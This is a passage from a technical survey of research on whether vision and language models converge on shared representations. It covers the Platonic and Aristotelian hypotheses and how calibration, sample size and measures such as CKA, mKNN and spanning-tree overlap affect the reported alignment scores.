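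The last control is a causal test in both networks. In network A, removing the feature's direction from the activations should change the behaviour that the researcher attributes to the feature, and removing a random direction of the same size should not. In network B, she can fit a linear map from the raw activations to the strength of A's feature, which avoids relying on B's dictionary. If the map predicts the feature on new text, B encodes the information, and she can test whether B uses it by changing B's activations along the corresponding direction. A similar change in behaviour would refute the claim that the feature is exclusive to A. If B's behaviour stays the same, B may encode the information without using it.

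If the map fails, network B may lack the feature or encode it nonlinearly. Either result supports the claim only if the procedure also passes a positive control in B, using a feature that both networks are known to use.

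## The dispute over low scores between vision and language models

Between 2024 and 2026, five groups of researchers compared many of the same vision and language models. They mostly agree on the measurements but disagree about what the low scores mean and whether the models become more alike as they improve.

### A score of 0.16 out of 1

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects; images and text correspond to the shadows.

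Their theoretical argument assumes an idealized world of separate events, each corresponding to exactly one image and one text. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. For some of these learners, in the best solution, the inner product of two observations' representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the observations occur together than chance would predict. Two images occur together exactly as often as the two matching texts, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same inner products. The distances between their representations would also match, and their CKA and mKNN would both be 1.

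Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models, then computed mKNN with k = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better also scored higher with vision models, especially the more capable vision models, but the scores only reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

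A score of 0.16 means that, on average, the two models share 1.6 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Shuffled scores should vary around that value by only about 0.001, so picking the best of several hundred layer pairs would add a few thousandths at most. Chance therefore can't explain the result. But 0.16 is well below the scores of roughly 0.48 to 0.68 that *Back into Plato's Cave* reports between pairs of vision models on similarly varied images.

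Neither comparison shows what the models share. Suppose two models sort the 1,024 inputs into the same 16 categories of 64, and an input's 10 nearest neighbours always come from its own category. If the models arrange the inputs within each category in unrelated ways, an input's two sets of neighbours are random selections of 10 from the same 63 inputs, so the expected mKNN is 10/63, or about 0.16. Agreement on the 16 categories alone would therefore produce the observed score, but partial agreement at a finer level could produce it too.

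The captions may also lower the scores. Huh and colleagues accept that a text can't convey everything in an image, and suggest that the information they share limits how closely the models can align. To test this, they used a language model to shorten very detailed image captions to different lengths. Scores were higher with the longer captions.

### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 inputs with 204 pairs of models. Some of the language models had layers eight times as wide as the number of inputs, which inflates CKA, so the researchers calibrated each pair's highest score against the highest scores from shuffled inputs. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's capability.

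| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA (CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close inputs, and found no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present this weaker claim as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

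These results concern whether scores rise with capability, not how high the scores are. Scores can be well above chance for every pair of models without rising with capability, and they can rise but still be low. The calibrated correlation for CKA is 0.45, weaker than before calibration but not zero.

Shi and colleagues argue that this kind of calibration can remove a real trend, because the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold for the maximum CKA. In some model families, larger models have layers with higher chance levels, so the threshold rises with model size.

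Suppose a small model has a raw maximum of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.22. A larger model with a raw maximum of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.20 has a calibrated score of (0.36 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.20. The raw score rose with model size, but the calibrated score fell because the threshold rose more. mKNN avoids this problem because its chance level is constant.

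Shi and colleagues tested the argument on four families of language models, scoring each model by its maximum CKA with each of 17 vision models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between language-model size and this score, averaged over the vision models, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gröger and colleagues.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
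|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the highest chance level among the layers, as it must for the argument to hold. The trend remained in Pythia because its raw scores grew by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters, while the threshold grew by only 0.0063. In the other three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score.

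However, two of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed. They had preregistered that calibration would also substantially reduce the trend for Pythia, and it did not. The second failure is a bigger problem for their argument. If the trend disappears only because the analyst takes the maximum before calibrating, then calibrating each pair of layers first should preserve it. They predicted this for LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed, to −0.88. Some of the growth in the LLaMA-1 family's raw scores therefore probably came from rising chance levels, as Gröger and colleagues had argued. The evidence is also weak, because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this test, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

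When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, comparing only the middle layers or only the last ones, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that whether global geometry converges is still an open question.

Even that result depends on how the analyst prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped unusually large values before scaling each activation vector to length one, and later studies mostly did the same. After subtracting the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Without clipping, a few very large activations may dominate the distances. The rise in mKNN is the one trend that both hypotheses rely on, and in the BLOOMZ family it depends on clipping.

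These groups therefore disagree mostly because they choose layers differently, not because they measured different things in the models.

### What happens in a larger sample

In a sample of 1,024, even an input's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* extends the comparison to much larger samples, using DINOv2 for vision and OpenLLaMA 3B for language. With k = 10, mKNN was 0.135 for the original 1,024 inputs and fell to 0.008 when the same inputs could have neighbours among 15 million images and captions from the web. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when k was always 1 percent of the sample, the score stayed about the same as the sample grew.

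The two models that agree only on 16 categories would show a similar pattern. In a sample of one million, each category has 62,500 members, so two random selections of 10 from the same category rarely overlap, and mKNN is 0.00016. With k = 10,000, it is 0.16 again. The score is lower at k = 10 because, in a sample this large, a small k tests whether the models agree within categories.

The real scores fell more slowly than in this example. Two models that agreed only on categories would need about 12,000 categories of 1,250 members each to score 0.008 among 15 million candidates. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA may therefore agree on more than broad topics. But part of this agreement is trivial, because most of the matches that remained in the larger samples were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

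Shi and colleagues explain the fall in more general terms. A boundary around an input separates its k nearest neighbours in model A from all other inputs. The input's neighbours differ in model B to the extent that B moves some inputs out across this boundary and others in. With k fixed, a larger sample draws the boundary closer to the input, so mKNN compares the models over shorter distances. Shi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected number of replaced neighbours is close to the expected number of inputs that B moves out across a suitably chosen boundary.

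They then measured mKNN on samples of 256 to 16,384 captioned images. With k = 10, the median score for pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, a loss of about a third each time the sample doubled. The score for unrelated models would halve with each doubling. Pairs of vision models lost about 14 percent per doubling, and pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds lost less than 1 percent. When k was the same share of the sample, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4 percent of each other.

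A larger sample therefore lowers mKNN only when the models disagree about close neighbours. In a similar control in *Back into Plato's Cave*, k = 1 scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models as the sample grew to one million. The drop in scores between vision and language models persisted with other models, with layers chosen again at each sample size, and with new captions of about 500 words, although the longer captions raised the scores overall.

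Shi and colleagues could not fully test their account. They planned to predict mKNN on new data, but every method they tried for estimating the necessary quantities failed a preliminary check on synthetic data, so they did not run the test. They also conjectured that mKNN would rise with sample size for some pairs of models. They found no such pair, and their procedure misclassified a synthetic one, so that part of the conjecture remains untested.

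The sample size also affects what counts as local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent, which may include everything on the same broad topic. *Back into Plato's Cave* therefore interprets the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues still found after calibration as reflecting coarse, global structure. The trend with capability supports this reading, since in a sample of one million it disappeared for k = 10 and returned when k was 1 percent of the sample. However, differences between models look small when every score is close to zero, so a flat plot does not show that the models' ranking has changed.

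The two groups' measurements do not conflict. Vision and language models share some of their nearest 1 percent of neighbours but few of their very closest ones. The evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis comes from neighbourhoods of 1 percent and does not extend to much smaller ones.

### Spanning trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. The trend in mKNN survived calibration while the trend in CKA weakened, but the two measures differ in two ways. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on how far apart the inputs are. Comparing them therefore cannot show which difference explains why only the CKA trend weakened.

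To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. Each model's tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that the two trees share. They also made stricter versions of mKNN and the tree score, which count a shared link less if its length differs between the models.

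| | Which inputs are linked | How long the links are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | mKNN: trend survives calibration | mKNN weighted by distance: trend weakens |
| Global | Tree overlap: trend survives calibration | Tree overlap weighted by distance: trend weakens |

On the same 204 pairs of models, every mKNN and tree score was significantly above chance, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that the models converge in their relations between inputs, both locally and globally, but much less in their distances.

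The results on distances depend heavily on τ, which sets how strictly the test compares the lengths of a shared link in the two models. The link's weight is exp(−|ln(d_A/d_B)|/τ), where d_A and d_B are those lengths after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. On average, mKNN retained 85.6 percent of its unweighted value at τ = 1, 39.2 percent at τ = 0.1 and 5.8 percent at τ = 0.01. The tree score fell at nearly the same rate.

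These percentages are about what one would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by about 20 percent, a moderate disagreement. You and colleagues recognize that stricter tests must give lower scores, so they rely on the trend with model size, which also weakened. But a strict test depends on the few links whose lengths happen to match almost exactly. This makes the scores noisier, and noise alone could weaken a trend.

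Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap is a global measure. The tree can be built by going through all possible links from shortest to longest and adding each one that joins two groups not yet connected. An input's shortest link is the one to its nearest neighbour, so the procedure reaches that link while the input is still unconnected, and adds it. The tree therefore contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. A single link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two inputs, so these links make up at least half the tree.

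In practice, the proportion was about 85 percent. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links also made up about 88 percent of the links the two trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a high correlation between their two measures.

The other 15 percent of each tree consists of bridges, which connect separate clusters. Only the bridges carry information beyond nearest neighbours. They account for about 12 percent of the shared links, so the models agree on them nearly as often as on the other links. Bridges overlapped more than chance would predict in 93 percent of the pairs at the middle layer and in all of them at the last layer. But Shi and colleagues found no statistically reliable increase in this overlap with model size. So You and colleagues are right that the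 models share some structure beyond close neighbours, but the trend in tree overlap does not establish that this structure is converging.

### Disagreements about the models

Even if everyone used the same sample, layers and measure, it would still be unclear whether vision and language models order the distances between inputs in the same way but space them differently. Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can agree on the order of every distance and still have a CKA close to zero. They also prove, for an idealized model of contrastive learning, that two common training objectives would produce the same order with different spacing. If this were true of real models, their representations would agree much more than a low CKA suggests.

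A curved relationship between the two models' distances does not seem to explain the low scores in this dispute. Shi and colleagues tried to predict the distances in one model from those in the other, first with a straight line and then with a curve of any shape that preserves their order. The curve explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy than the line, so the order of the distances must differ between the models.

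The theory also failed a test on small image networks trained with the two objectives. Shi and colleagues had predicted that pairs of networks would agree on the order of distances, but all 64 pairs did not agree even on neighbours. In a separate experiment, they expected networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to agree on neighbours unreliably across training runs. But with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed to within the tolerance Shi and colleagues had set.

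*Back into Plato's Cave* examines where vision and language models disagree, using ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with captions of up to 500 words. For each measure, the score between two vision models serves as a ceiling. Linear CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of this ceiling, while RSA reached 51 to 58 percent. When the researchers kept only the three directions with the most variance in each model, RSA was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they added the rest, even though the extra directions carried structure that each kind of model represented consistently. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words.

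The researchers conclude that the models share coarse structure but organize the details differently. Their result for RSA computed only among images of the same class fits this less well. This should be the finest comparison, yet it reached 77 to 85 percent of its ceiling, a larger share than RSA over all images. A lower ceiling within classes could explain part of this. Even so, missing detail in the captions is unlikely to explain the whole gap between vision and language models.

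Separate work that Shi and colleagues describe also suggests coarse agreement. Schnaus and colleagues aligned image and text representations by rotating one onto the other without matched pairs. On average, 15 percent of the candidates ranked ahead of an image's true partner, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 0.06 percent for CLIP, which learned from matched images and captions.

It is also unclear whether the trend will continue. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests 55 language models on the original 1,024 inputs, including recent ones that outperform those in the study by Huh and colleagues. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to next-word prediction, the original line still had some predictive value, with an R² of 0.30 and 0.49.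 The answer therefore depends partly on how one measures capability. The test used only versions of DINOv2 as vision models, so it does not show what would happen if vision models improved as well. A rising score would not settle the dispute either, because it could result from larger models having less superposition.

Pairing images and captions one-to-one creates a problem that more capable models can't solve, because many captions could describe the same image and many images could fit the same caption. When the researchers added several generated images for each caption, an image's nearest neighbours were often other images of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours belonged to different images. mKNN fell for every fixed k they tried, and also when k was 1 percent of the sample. They attribute the drop to the measure, because a difference in how densely the two sets are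 filled lowers the score as if the models themselves differed.

All of these measures compare geometry, so they do not show whether the models encode the same features. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear projection and got good performance on image captioning and questions about images. The vision model must therefore encode much of what those tasks require in a form that a linear map can pass to the language model, despite the low mKNN between models of these kinds. As with other stitches trained on a task, this does not prove that the language model had learned the same visual features from text. A map fitted to the activations themselves would provide stronger evidence if it recovered specific features, such as colour or the number of objects, on new pairs of images and captions.
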